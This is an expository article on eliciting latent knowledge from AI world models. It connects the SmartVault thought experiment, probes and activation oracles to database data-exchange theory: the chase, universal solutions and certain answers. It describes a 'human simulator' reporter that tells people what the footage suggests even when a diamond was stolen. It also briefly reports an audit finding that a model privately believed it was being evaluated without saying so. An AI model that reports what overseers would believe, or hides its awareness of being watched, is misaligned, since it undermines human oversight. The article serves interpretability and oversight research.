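# When a translation between a learned world model and human concepts gives trustworthy answers

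## Asking a machine's world model a question in human words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. The system runs many candidate sequences through the predictor, scores the predicted footage with a model of human judgement, and carries out the sequence that scores best.

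The scheme fails when the footage looks good but the outcome is bad. A thief may have swapped the diamond for a copy, or the camera may be showing an old picture. Extra cameras make this harder, but a clever enough plan can defeat them too. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor still contains the missing information. If it correctly forecasts a steady picture of a diamond because someone is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in its calculation. A person would therefore like to ask the predictor directly whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

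A trained system's learned world model is the part of its internal state that represents how things stand in the world, and the machine state is that representation on one occasion. Neither is labelled in English. Christiano and colleagues work with a simplified case in which the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which, but the two nets have different variables. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. To answer a question about where the diamond is, a translation has to find the position that holds the diamond, determine which of the person's options covers that position, and set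 the person's variable to that option.

This procedure translates the machine state into the human vocabulary, the predicates people use to ask questions. It adds no knowledge about the vault, but whoever builds it has to know what the machine's variables stand for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described learning to map between an AI's world model and a human's as the core difficulty. Grid positions are an easy case, but a predictor might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social trends without representing any individual person. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not resemble concepts at all.

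### The direct translator and the human simulator

A reporter is a trained system that answers human questions from another system's machine state. In the vault, it is an extra output attached to the predictor, and it shares the predictor's computation up to the point where the predictor has inferred what is happening. Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator uses the kind of procedure just described to translate the predictor's variables into the person's. The human simulator takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

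Suppose two plans lead to the same footage, and both involve actions too complicated for anyone to follow. Under one plan the diamond stays on its pedestal, while under the other a thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, because the predictor's internal state differs. The human simulator answers "yes" both times, because a person watching the footage would. The two reporters agree in the ordinary cases that people can label with confidence, so training on correct answers may select the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "evaluation simulator", since something other than a person may mark the answers during training.

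In 2021 such a reporter was a thought experiment, but similar tools now exist. The simplest is a probe, a small model trained to detect a human concept in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer arbitrary questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair one module that turns an activation into text with another that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, yet the descriptions grew more informative as training went on. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases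 where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

There is practical demand for such tools. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Fluent answers can mislead, however. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer is plain text with no sign of certainty. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a simple check in which the describing model gets the question and the text the target model read, but not the activations. On some tasks the activations seemed to add nothing. A correct answer on such a task is weak evidence that the describing model translated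 the target model's internal state, since it could have worked out the answer from the text.

### A world model as a diagram of functions

Whether a network has a world model to translate is itself open to dispute, partly because people use the term loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that an experimenter can test. They arrange the world, the network and the supposed model in a diagram, where each arrow is a function:

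```
         f1          f2
    X -------> Z -------> Y
    ^          |
  α |          | g
    |          v
    W -------> M
         φ1
```

W is the world, and the observation function α turns a state of the world into an input in X. The first part of the network, f1, turns the input into activations in Z, and the rest of the network, f2, turns the activations into an output in Y. M is the candidate world model, a much simpler space than W. The function φ1 leads from the world directly to M, and g reads M off the activations. The network contains the world model M if

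φ1 = g ∘ f1 ∘ α,

where the right-hand side means: apply α, then f1, then g.

A diagram commutes when any two routes from one space to another give the same result. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. W is a real living room, X holds the camera images, and M is the robot's state on a floor plan. One route is to measure the robot's position in the room directly and mark it on the floor plan. The other is to photograph the room, run the network part of the way on the image, and read the position from the activations. Wherever the robot stands, both routes must give the same position, so if it is two metres from the north wall, both must place it two metres from that wall. Real networks rarely achieve exact equality, so Li and colleagues require only a good approximation. They add that a network that fits the diagram roughly may be combining a world model with shortcuts.

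The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because for any function g, it holds by construction if φ1 is defined as g ∘ f1 ∘ α. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ1 to come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter fixes beforehand. The usual choice for g is a linear function, which makes it a linear probe. φ1 may be any function a person can describe or label. If g were very complex, success would mostly show that the input held enough information to reconstruct M and that f1 had not destroyed it.

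Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. M counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function computes it from the input. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so a linear map of the world inside a language model may not count as learned. M counts as "emergent" only if no simple function recovers it from the output. A network built to measure sentiment will naturally represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent. Li and colleagues define a separate requirement, causal completeness, which holds when M determines everything the network outputs.

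Li and colleagues do not discuss the vault, but it fits their diagram well. W is the vault and everyone in it, X is the early footage and the planned actions, Z is the machine states, and Y is the predicted footage. M is the set of statements in the human vocabulary, φ1 is the verdict of someone who could walk in and inspect the pedestal, and g is the reporter. The direct translator maps Z straight to M, while the human simulator first computes Y from Z and then infers M from Y and X. When the footage is accurate, both give φ1's verdict, so the diagram commutes for either. When someone makes the footage misleading, the human simulator gives the wrong answer. A test confined to accurate footage would therefore establish at most what Li and colleagues call a local world model, one where the equation holds on a subset of W. They suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose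 systems.

Li and colleagues have good reason to require a simple g, since a complicated one could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. But Christiano and colleagues point out in their work on ELK that direct translation may become more and more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious upper limit. A network could then contain an accurate picture of the vault that fails the definition because only a complicated g could extract it. A failed search with linear probes therefore does not show that the knowledge is absent.

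### The same problem in databases

Database researchers have long studied a problem with the same structure, which they call data exchange. One organisation stores its data under its own headings, another asks questions under different headings, and a mapping connects the two. Their vocabulary is useful here because it allows for mappings that don't determine a single translation. The function g in the diagram assigns exactly one point of M to each machine state, whereas a data-exchange mapping is a set of conditions that the source data and the translated data must jointly meet. Many different translations may meet those conditions, or none may.

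| Term | Meaning | Example in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The available predicates, each with a fixed number of places | `In(thing, place)`, `Opened(person, door)` |
| Fact | One predicate with its places filled | `In(diamond, vault)` |
| Constant | The name of a definite thing | `diamond`, `vault` |
| Query | A question in the terms of a schema | Who opened the door? |
| Positive query | A query built from "and", "or" and "there is", without negation or inequality | Is there someone who opened the door and is in the vault? |
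| Labelled null | A placeholder for something that exists but whose identity the mapping leaves open | `Opened(N1, door)` |
| Open world, closed world | Unstated facts may be true (open), or count as false (closed) | With no fact `In(thief, vault)`, a thief may be inside (open) or is not (closed) |

Labelled nulls need the most care. Suppose the machine state determines that somebody opened the door and left with a bag, but the mapping gives no way to tell who it was. The translation can record `Opened(N1, door)` and `Carried(N1, bag)`, where repeating N1 preserves the information that one person did both. If it used N1 for the opener and N2 for the carrier, they could still be the same person, because different nulls can stand for the same thing. The answer to "Did somebody open the door?" is yes, but "Did somebody other than the guard open the door?" has no clear answer, because N1 may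 be the guard. The words "other than" also add an inequality, so the second question is not a positive query.

The choice between an open and a closed world matters most when the answer is "no". If a reporter answers "no" to "Is there a thief in the vault?", it may have found a machine state that rules out a thief, or it may have found nothing about thieves and answered "no" by default. A person deciding whether to send a guard would want to know which, but the answer is the same in both cases.

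In the AI problem, the machine state is the source data, and the variables of the learned world model, whatever they are, form the source schema. The human vocabulary is the target schema, and a person's question is a query over it. The mapping is the set of rules or the trained reader, such as a probe or reporter, that connects the two schemas. A solution is any set of facts in the human vocabulary that satisfies the mapping for the given machine state.

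Trained networks differ from databases in ways that weaken the comparison. Nobody designed a network's internal variables, whereas somebody designed a database's source schema and can usually supply the documentation. A machine state is a long list of real numbers that may encode probabilities, as the vault predictor's does, rather than the definite facts an ordinary database holds. A trained reporter also usually returns a single answer without showing which other answers its training would have allowed. Applying a database theorem to a network requires an assumption about how to read activations as facts, and that assumption can be wrong.

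### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a reporter has answered that the diamond is in the vault. Someone who wants to rely on this has three things to ask:

1. Does the answer follow from the mapping, given the machine state?
2. Is the mapping the right one?
3. Is the machine state true of the world?

An answer can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. If the mapping yields only `Opened(N1, door)` and the reporter says the guard opened the door, the reporter is guessing. The mapping may be sound and its source accurate, but the answer does not follow from them. The human simulator's answer does follow from its mapping, and the predictor may represent the theft correctly, but the simulator uses the wrong mapping, which connects footage to human beliefs. The predictor itself can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues allow that a human operator of the vault may think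 of a trick that the AI misses, in which case the direct translator will faithfully report the AI's mistake.

Each question needs different evidence. Whether an answer follows from the mapping and the machine state is a matter of logic, and this is where database theory helps most. Judging the mapping requires finding out what the machine's variables stand for, and judging the machine state requires looking in the vault. It is easy to mistake success on one question for success on another, especially when a reporter has a good record. In ordinary cases, where the predictor is right and the footage is accurate, the record would look the same whichever reporter produced it.

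Friedl and colleagues formally define an answer as truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and as honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. An agent with a mistaken model can therefore give an honest answer that is wrong. They also prove that in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide once the agent's capability passes a certain threshold, provided the agent is in a position to guess the variable correctly.

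It does not settle the choice of mapping, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model and the true model of the environment share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. In the vault example, the predictor would already need a variable for the diamond's location, with the person's own options as its values. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and ask what could count as an honest answer when the variable in the question corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

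## Writing a translation as rules

Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005), in *Data exchange*, gave the definition of a mapping that most later work on databases uses. A mapping has four parts:

(S, T, Σst, Σt)

S is the source schema and T is the target schema, and the two share no predicates. Σst is a set of source-to-target rules, and Σt is a set of target constraints, which use only the target vocabulary. For a learned world model, Σt contains whatever people take for granted about their own terms, for instance that a thing cannot be in two places at once. A solution for a set I of source facts is a finite set J of target facts such that I and J together satisfy Σst, and J on its own satisfies Σt.

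The definition came from work on Clio, an IBM prototype that generated such rules semi-automatically and used them to fill in target data. Its designers had relied on intuition to decide what to fill in when the rules didn't specify it, and they wanted a formal justification.

### The vault as facts and rules

Suppose that someone has already turned the vault predictor's machine state into six facts:

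```
At(b1, r9)    At(b3, r9)    Sig(b1, s7)
Gone(b2)      Gone(b4)      Badge(p1)
```

Here `b1` to `b4` are objects that the predictor tracks and `p1` is a person. `r9` is a region of space, and `s7` is a pattern in the way an object reflects light. `Gone` applies to objects that have left the building. Four rules translate these facts into the human vocabulary:

```
At(x, r9)   →  InVault(x)
Sig(x, s7)  →  Diamond(x)
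Gone(x)     →  ∃p Took(p, x)
Badge(x)    →  Guard(x)
```

The symbol ∃p means "there is some p", so under the third rule, if something is gone, somebody took it. For now there are no target constraints. Two of the rules use constants, `r9` and `s7`. Fagin and colleagues leave constants out of their rules to keep the presentation simple, but note that their results extend to rules with constants. These constants encode much of what the rule writer had to know about the machine's variables.

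All four rules are instances of one general form:

∀x (φ(x) → ∃y ψ(x, y))

where x and y stand for lists of variables, φ is a set of source facts joined by "and", and ψ is a set of target facts joined by "and". Wherever the pattern φ occurs in the source, ψ must occur in the target.

A global-as-view rule defines a human term from machine terms. Its left side may combine several machine facts, but its right side is a single human fact with no "there is", as in `Sig(x, s7) → Diamond(x)`. A local-as-view rule describes a machine term in human terms. Its left side is a single machine predicate, and its right side may combine several human facts and mention things the source does not identify, as in `Gone(x) → ∃p Took(p, x)`. Some rules, such as `Badge(x) → Guard(x)`, fit both descriptions. The general form also allows rules that fit neither, such as

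```
Gone(x) ∧ Sig(x, s7)  →  ∃p (Took(p, x) ∧ Thief(p))
```

under which some thief took any diamond that is gone.

Interpretability researchers work in both directions but don't use these names. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) contrasts classifiers that map a network's activations to the concepts of an ontology (an organised vocabulary of classes) with concept induction, which uses a logical expression to describe what a neuron responds to. The classifiers resemble global-as-view rules, and concept induction resembles local-as-view rules. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), researchers ran 1,370 annotated images through an image classifier, recorded the activations of one layer, and used concept induction to label its neurons. Neuron 49 received the label footboard(x) ∧ chain(x). The evidence doesn't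 justify turning this label into the rule `N49(x) → Footboard(x) ∧ Chain(x)`, because the rule allows no exceptions and the label only summarises what tends to activate the neuron.

The rules also apply in only one direction. Under `At(x, r9) → InVault(x)`, everything in region 9 is inside the vault, but an object can be inside the vault without being in region 9. A solution may therefore contain `InVault(b2)` even though no machine fact supports it.

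Target constraints come in two kinds. Some have the same form as the rules above, but with human terms on both sides. Others force two values to be equal, such as

```
Took(p, x) ∧ Took(q, x)  →  p = q
```

under which no object has two takers. None of these forms can express "a guard or a thief took it" or "nobody took it", because a right side cannot contain "or" or "not". Researchers accept this limit because a freer language makes basic problems unsolvable. With arbitrary first-order formulas, Kolaitis (2005), in *Schema Mappings, Data Exchange, and Metadata Management*, notes, there is a fixed mapping for which no algorithm can decide whether a given source has a solution.

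### Running the chase

The chase is a procedure that builds a solution by applying the rules until none of them applies. It starts from the source facts and an empty target. At each step it looks for a rule whose left side matches existing facts but whose right side does not yet hold for that match. It then adds the right side, using a new labelled null for each "there is" variable. In database papers, labelled nulls are often written as ⊥1, ⊥2 and so on.

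| Step | Machine fact | Fact added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `At(b1, r9)` | `InVault(b1)` |
| 2 | `At(b3, r9)` | `InVault(b3)` |
| 3 | `Sig(b1, s7)` | `Diamond(b1)` |
| 4 | `Gone(b2)` | `Took(⊥1, b2)` |
| 5 | `Gone(b4)` | `Took(⊥2, b4)` |
| 6 | `Badge(p1)` | `Guard(p1)` |

After step 6 every rule holds, and the chase stops with

J = {InVault(b1), InVault(b3), Diamond(b1), Took(⊥1, b2), Took(⊥2, b4), Guard(p1)}.

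Step 5 needs a new null because `Took(⊥1, b2)` gives a taker for b2 but not for b4. J leaves open whether the same person took both objects, whether the guard took either of them, and what b3 is.

The order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose the machine state also contained `Holds(p1, b2)`, and a fifth rule turned `Holds(p, x)` into `Took(p, x)`. If the chase applies this rule first, it adds `Took(p1, b2)`. The rule for `Gone` then adds nothing for b2, because b2 already has a taker. If the chase applies the rule for `Gone` first, the target ends up with both `Took(⊥1, b2)` and `Took(p1, b2)`.

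Equality constraints change values instead of adding facts. Under the constraint that no object has two takers, the chase would replace ⊥1 with p1 everywhere. If the two values that must be equal are both nulls, the chase replaces one with the other. If they are different constants, the chase cannot make them equal and fails.

### Universal solutions and the core

J is one of infinitely many solutions for the vault, since adding facts to it always gives another. Fagin and colleagues compare solutions using homomorphisms. A homomorphism from J to J′ is a function h on the values in J that leaves every constant unchanged and preserves facts. This means that if `Took(a, b)` is in J, then `Took(h(a), h(b))` is in J′, and the same holds for every other predicate. h can map a null to a constant or to another null.

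A universal solution is a solution that has a homomorphism into every solution. It contains what the mapping requires and makes no further assumptions.

| Change to J | Still a solution? | Universal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| ⊥1 replaces ⊥2, so one person took both objects | Yes | No |
| p1 replaces ⊥1 and ⊥2, so the guard took both objects | Yes | No |
| Add `Diamond(b3)` | Yes | No |
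| Add `Took(⊥3, b2)` | Yes | Yes |

When ⊥1 replaces ⊥2, the new set contains `Took(⊥1, b2)` and `Took(⊥1, b4)`. A homomorphism back to J would have to send ⊥1 to a single value that took both objects, and J has no such value. A homomorphism from J to the new set does exist, and it sends both of J's nulls to ⊥1. Fagin, Kolaitis and Popa give an example with the same structure in a companion article on data exchange. In their example, Alice and Bob each work in an unknown department. A solution that uses one null for both departments is not universal, because it adds the assumption that they work in the same one.

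Whenever the chase stops without failing, its result is a universal solution. To see why, take any solution J′ and build a homomorphism h into it as the chase runs. At the start there are only source facts, and h leaves their values unchanged. When a rule adds facts with a new null, J′ contains a value that fills the same role, because J′ satisfies the rule, and h can send the null to that value. When an equality constraint merges two values, h has already sent both to the same value, because J′ satisfies the constraint. At the end, h is a homomorphism from the chase result to J′. A universal solution is enough to answer every positive query correctly, as the next section explains.

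Universal solutions can contain redundant facts. `Took(⊥3, b2)` adds nothing to J, since ⊥3 may be the same person as ⊥1, but someone counting the `Took` facts might think there had been three thefts. The core of a set of facts is a subset that the whole set can map into by a homomorphism, and that cannot map into any smaller subset. All universal solutions for the same source have the same core, apart from the names of the nulls. Fagin, Kolaitis and Popa prove that this core is the smallest universal solution for the rules and constraints described here.

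In the vault example, J is its own core. In the variant with `Holds(p1, b2)`, the core omits `Took(⊥1, b2)`, because ⊥1 can map to p1. Kolaitis describes a simple algorithm for mappings whose only target constraints are equalities. It runs the chase, then deletes facts one at a time as long as the source-to-target rules still hold.

### When the chase does not stop, or fails

The chase always stops if there are no target constraints, but it may continue forever if there are. Fagin and colleagues give an example in which every manager must be an employee, and every employee must have a department with a manager. Starting from a manager called Mary, the chase adds an unknown department in which Mary works, then an unknown manager for that department, then a department for that manager, and so on. Finite solutions exist, but each assumes something extra, such as that Mary works in the department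 she manages, so none is universal. If people know that managers always work in the departments they manage, they can add this as a constraint, and the chase stops.

A condition called weak acyclicity guarantees that the chase stops. It concerns a graph with one node for each place in each target predicate. For every target constraint that adds facts, and every variable that occurs on both of its sides, draw an ordinary arrow from the variable's place on the left to its place on the right. Then draw a special arrow from its place on the left to the place of each "there is" variable on the right. The constraints are weakly acyclic if no cycle of arrows contains a special one. Take the constraint

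```
Sent(q, p)  →  ∃r Sent(r, q)
```

under which every sender has a sender. The variable q starts in the first place of `Sent`, and the new variable r goes into that same place, so a special arrow leads from the place back to itself. Each new null can then call for another.

For weakly acyclic constraints, with or without equality constraints, Fagin and colleagues prove that the number of chase steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the source. They sort places into levels by the largest number of special arrows on any path leading to them. Places at level zero never receive new nulls, and the number of new nulls at each later level is at most a polynomial in the number of values at the levels before it. Because there are finitely many levels, the total number of new nulls is also at most a polynomial in the size of the source.

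This polynomial bound holds when the rules are fixed and only the source facts vary. Barceló, in *Logical Foundations of Relational Data Exchange*, reports that when the rules count as part of the input, even checking whether a solution exists can take exponential time. A database mapping usually has few rules and a lot of data, but a mapping for a large network might have more rules than any one machine state has facts. The bound may therefore be less reassuring for large networks.

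When the chase fails, no solution exists. Suppose people are sure that there is only one diamond, and add the constraint

```
Diamond(x) ∧ Diamond(y)  →  x = y
```

If the machine state also contains `Sig(b3, s7)`, the chase derives both `Diamond(b1)` and `Diamond(b3)`. It then fails because it would have to make b1 equal to b3, which are different constants. The failure does not show which part is wrong. A thief may have left a copy that reflects light like a diamond, in which case the rule for `Sig` is too broad. The predictor may be mistaken about b3, or the owner may have bought a second diamond.

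Anyone who queries the mapping needs to know when it has no solutions, because any statement is then trivially "true in every solution". *Exchange-Repairs* (ten Cate, Halpert and Kolaitis, 2015) points out that every yes-or-no question then gets the answer "yes". The answer would be "yes" both to whether the guard took b4 and to whether a diamond is in the vault, and neither answer would carry any information.

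### A probe as a rule

The worked example started from facts like `Sig(b1, s7)`, but a network contains numbers. A linear probe for diamonds multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold τ. As a rule, this would be

```
Σi w(i) · act(i, x) ≥ τ   →   Diamond(x)
```

where act(i, x) is the activation of unit i for object x, and w(i) is the probe's weight for that unit.

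The left side is not a conjunction of facts, so this is not yet a rule in the sense above. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) describes a formal setting in which the left side makes sense. Grohe treats a neural network as a weighted structure, which is a finite set of nodes with relations between them and functions that assign numbers to nodes or pairs of nodes. Ordinary first-order logic, even with arithmetic, cannot express the weighted sum that a neuron computes, but adding an operator for sums makes this possible. Grohe uses the extended logic to ask questions about networks, not to translate their states. The left side of the probe rule becomes a formula in this logic if the activations and the probe's weights are added to the structure as functions.

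A simpler way to stay within the theory of the chase is to compute the sum in advance and record `Sig(x, s7)` as a source fact whenever the sum reaches τ. The rule is then `Sig(x, s7) → Diamond(x)`, as in the example, and all the theorems apply. However, the threshold is now applied when the source facts are constructed, a step the theorems do not cover.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a system that works much like this. They gave a language model passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. For each category, such as countries, a probe computes a score for every possible value at each token (a word or piece of a word). It returns the value with the highest score, or a null value if no score exceeds a threshold. This is not a labelled null, since it means only "nothing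 found here". A separate measure of how strongly two activations are bound together then matches each country, job or food to a name. The output is a set of facts such as `LivesIn(Alice, Laos)`. In the notation used here, the rule for countries is global-as-view:

```
Name(s, n) ∧ Country(t, c) ∧ Bound(s, t)  →  LivesIn(n, c)
```

where s and t are positions in the text.

Writing a probe as a rule discards the strength of the signal, because a score just above the threshold produces the same fact as one far above it. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes belief from credence, or degree of belief, and notes that probing has no obvious extension to probabilities. If the vault predictor gives a 60 per cent chance that b1 is the diamond, writing `Diamond(b1)` overstates that chance, and leaving it out omits that b1 is probably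 the diamond. Keeping the raw score does not fix this, since a probe's score need not be a probability.

Choosing the highest score can also hide a conflict. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained a linear probe to read the contents of beakers from a language model's representation of a short text. For each beaker, the probe picks the amount and colour with the highest score, so it always satisfies the target constraint that a beaker has only one state. But if two states had almost equal scores, the probe would choose one without any warning. A mapping that recorded every state above a threshold would make the chase fail and expose the conflict.

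A rule also has no error rate, because it applies to every x. Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple template sentences and measured how often the probes recovered all six facts in a passage, with none missing or added. The probes succeeded on 97 per cent of the template passages, 55 per cent of the same passages rewritten as short stories, and 26 per cent of the stories translated into Spanish. Part of the drop comes from requiring all six facts at once. If a probe got each fact right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all six right only about 53 per cent of the time. The chase would treat every fact the probes produced as certain, along with everything that follows from those facts.

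A measured error rate can be misleadingly low. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses 100 yes-or-no probes, one for each object that might be in a box, and warns that one of its accuracy measures can come out too high if every probe answers "not present". The paper also reports that the tested models do not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in the hidden state at the end of the text, so a rule that looked there for every box's contents would rely on source facts that the state does not reliably contain.

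Finally, rules cover only those features of the machine state that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of units, most of them zero at any moment. Chalmers discusses one with 34 million units, which Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. The human side of the mapping has a similar limit. A standard probe must be trained separately for each proposition and cannot return one that nobody anticipated, and Feng and colleagues' system can produce facts with only three predicates. In the vault example, if no rule mentions a feature that tracks tampering with the camera, that feature could switch on without changing any of the six facts in J.

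## Answers that hold in every world the rules allow

The vault example has infinitely many solutions, and a question can have different answers in different solutions. In some of them the guard took b2, and in others a stranger did. Database researchers deal with this by keeping only the answers that all solutions share. For a query q in the human vocabulary and a set I of machine facts, the certain answers are

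certain(q, I) = ⋂ { q(J) : J is a solution for I }

where q(J) is the set of answers to q in J, and ⋂ stands for whatever all these sets have in common. Libkin (2015) dates the formal definition to 35 years earlier, in work on databases with missing values. Fagin and colleagues adopted it for data exchange, partly because the result does not depend on which solution somebody happens to build.

A yes-or-no question has the certain answer "yes" if the statement it asks about is true in every solution, and "no" if the statement is false in every solution. If the statement is true in some solutions and false in others, the question has no certain answer.

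In the vault, no positive query has the certain answer "no", because adding facts to a solution produces another solution, and enough added facts make any positive query true. Target constraints can make a "no" certain. In the earlier variant, `Holds(p1, b2)` yields `Took(p1, b2)` and no object has two takers. "Did p2 take b2?" then has the certain answer "no", because p2 could also have taken b2 only if p1 and p2 were the same person.

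### Three questions about the vault

Nobody can check infinitely many solutions one by one. For positive queries, a single universal solution is enough. The chase produced this one:

J = {InVault(b1), InVault(b3), Diamond(b1), Took(⊥1, b2), Took(⊥2, b4), Guard(p1)}

Naive evaluation finds the certain answers to a positive query by evaluating the query on J as if the nulls ⊥1 and ⊥2 were ordinary names, then dropping every answer that contains a null.

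| Question | Query | Result on J | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a diamond in the vault? | ∃x (Diamond(x) ∧ InVault(x)) | True, with x = b1 | Yes |
| Did someone take b2? | ∃p Took(p, b2) | True, with p = ⊥1 | Yes |
| Who took b2? | Took(p, b2) | p = ⊥1 | None |

The second and third questions use the same fact, `Took(⊥1, b2)`. The null shows that someone took b2, but not who. The definition gives the same result. In one solution p1 is the only taker of b2 and in another a stranger is, so they have no answer in common.

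A reporter that replied "the guard" to the third question would give a possible answer, one that is correct in at least one solution. That is little reason to trust it, since even b1 is a possible taker of b2. No rule or constraint in the example requires takers to be people.

"Did one person take both b2 and b4?" is also a positive query. It is false on J because ⊥1 and ⊥2 count as different names there, so "yes" is not a certain answer. "No" is not certain either, because the guard may have taken both.

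### Why one universal solution is enough

Fagin and colleagues prove that naive evaluation of a positive query q on any universal solution J gives exactly the certain answers. One direction, that naive evaluation returns every certain answer, is immediate. A certain answer is correct in every solution, including J, so it appears in q(J). It contains only constants, so it remains when naive evaluation drops the answers with nulls.

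For the other direction, suppose t is an answer to q in J and contains no nulls. A positive query is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and at least one alternative must produce t. Some assignment g therefore gives each variable in that alternative a value in J and turns each of its conditions into a fact of J.

Because J is universal, there is a homomorphism h from J to any other solution J′. Applying g and then h turns every condition into a fact of J′. Since h leaves constants unchanged, t is also an answer in J′, and therefore in every solution.

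In the vault, the assignment for "Did someone take b2?" maps p to ⊥1. In a solution where the guard took b2, h maps ⊥1 to p1, and `Took(p1, b2)` makes the query true.

The proof depends on homomorphisms preserving positive queries. A homomorphism maps every fact of J to a fact of J′, but a fact absent from J may hold in J′. A homomorphism can also send two different nulls to the same value, so it does not preserve inequalities.

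Conversely, if a solution J gives the certain answers to every conjunctive query (a positive query without "or"), then J is universal. To prove this, Fagin and colleagues turn J into a query by joining all its facts with "and" and replacing each null with a variable under "there is". This query is true in J, so by assumption it is true in every solution. The values that make it true in a solution J′ define a homomorphism from J to J′.

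Any solution that is not universal therefore gives a wrong result for some positive query. For example, the solution that replaces both ⊥1 and ⊥2 with p1 satisfies all the rules, but the query "Who took b2?" then returns p1, a name that the machine state does not support.

These results hold whatever form the rules and constraints take, as long as a universal solution exists. They also cover queries with infinitely many alternatives, including some recursive questions, such as whether p1 sent the taker of b2 directly or through any number of intermediaries. If the mapping is fixed and the target constraints are weakly acyclic, the whole procedure for an ordinary positive query takes polynomial time in the number of machine facts.

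### Certain answers with nulls

The definition by intersection discards some certain information. Suppose a database contains only the fact R(⊥), and someone asks for everything in R. The answer is 1 if ⊥ stands for 1, and 2 if it stands for 2. The intersection of these answers is empty, although R certainly contains whatever ⊥ stands for.

Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Incomplete Data*, describe a definition that keeps this information. A valuation v replaces every null with a constant, using the same constant wherever that null occurs. A tuple t, which may contain nulls, is a certain answer with nulls to q on a database D if

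v(t) ∈ q(D′) for every valuation v and every world D′ compatible with v(D).

Under the closed-world assumption, v(D) is the only compatible world for a given v. Under the open-world assumption, a compatible world D′ contains v(D) and may contain further facts. For R(⊥), the certain answer with nulls is ⊥, because v(⊥) is in R for every v. Removing the answers that contain nulls leaves the certain answers as defined by intersection.

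This definition is stated for an incomplete database, but it also applies to a mapping without target constraints, because the open worlds of the universal solution J are then exactly the solutions that contain no nulls. The certain answer with nulls to "Who took b2?" is therefore ⊥1, which can help with later questions even though it does not identify the thief.

The textbook chapter *Incomplete Information* shows how dropping nulls between questions can lose answers that hold in every world. In its example, a table has a row (2, 0, v), where v is unknown. No complete row beginning with 2 is certain, because the last entry varies from world to world. If a system passes on only the certain rows, a follow-up question about the first two columns returns nothing, even though (2, 0) is certain.

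The same can happen in the vault. Suppose someone asks for a list of who took what, then asks which objects on the list are missing. No taker-object pair is certain, so an intersection-based list is empty, and so is the answer to the second question. If the list keeps `(⊥1, b2)` and `(⊥2, b4)`, the second answer is correctly b2 and b4. A reporter that answers questions in sequence should therefore keep its nulls until the last step. The chapter shows that this works for positive queries, provided the same null can occur more than once.

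Console and colleagues also discuss information-based certain answers, which treat the answer as a whole database. The certain answer is then the most informative database that is no more informative than the answer in any world. This might suit a question such as "How many objects are missing?", whose answer is a number that may not occur in the facts. But some first-order queries have no such answer under the open world, and even for a positive query the answer can be exponentially larger than the original database. Certain answers with nulls use only values that occur in the database, so for a fixed query their number is at most polynomial in the size of the database.

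### Which queries naive evaluation answers correctly

A person can apply naive evaluation to a query that is not positive. In *Naïve Evaluation of Queries over Incomplete Databases*, Gheerbrant, Libkin and Sirangelo work out when this gives the right result.

Replacing every null in an incomplete database D with its own new constant produces one of D's possible worlds. This world has the same structure as D, so naive evaluation of a yes-or-no query on D returns the query's truth value in this world. A certain query is true in every possible world, including this one, so naive evaluation never misses a certain "yes". Its only possible error is to return "yes" when the query is false in some other world.

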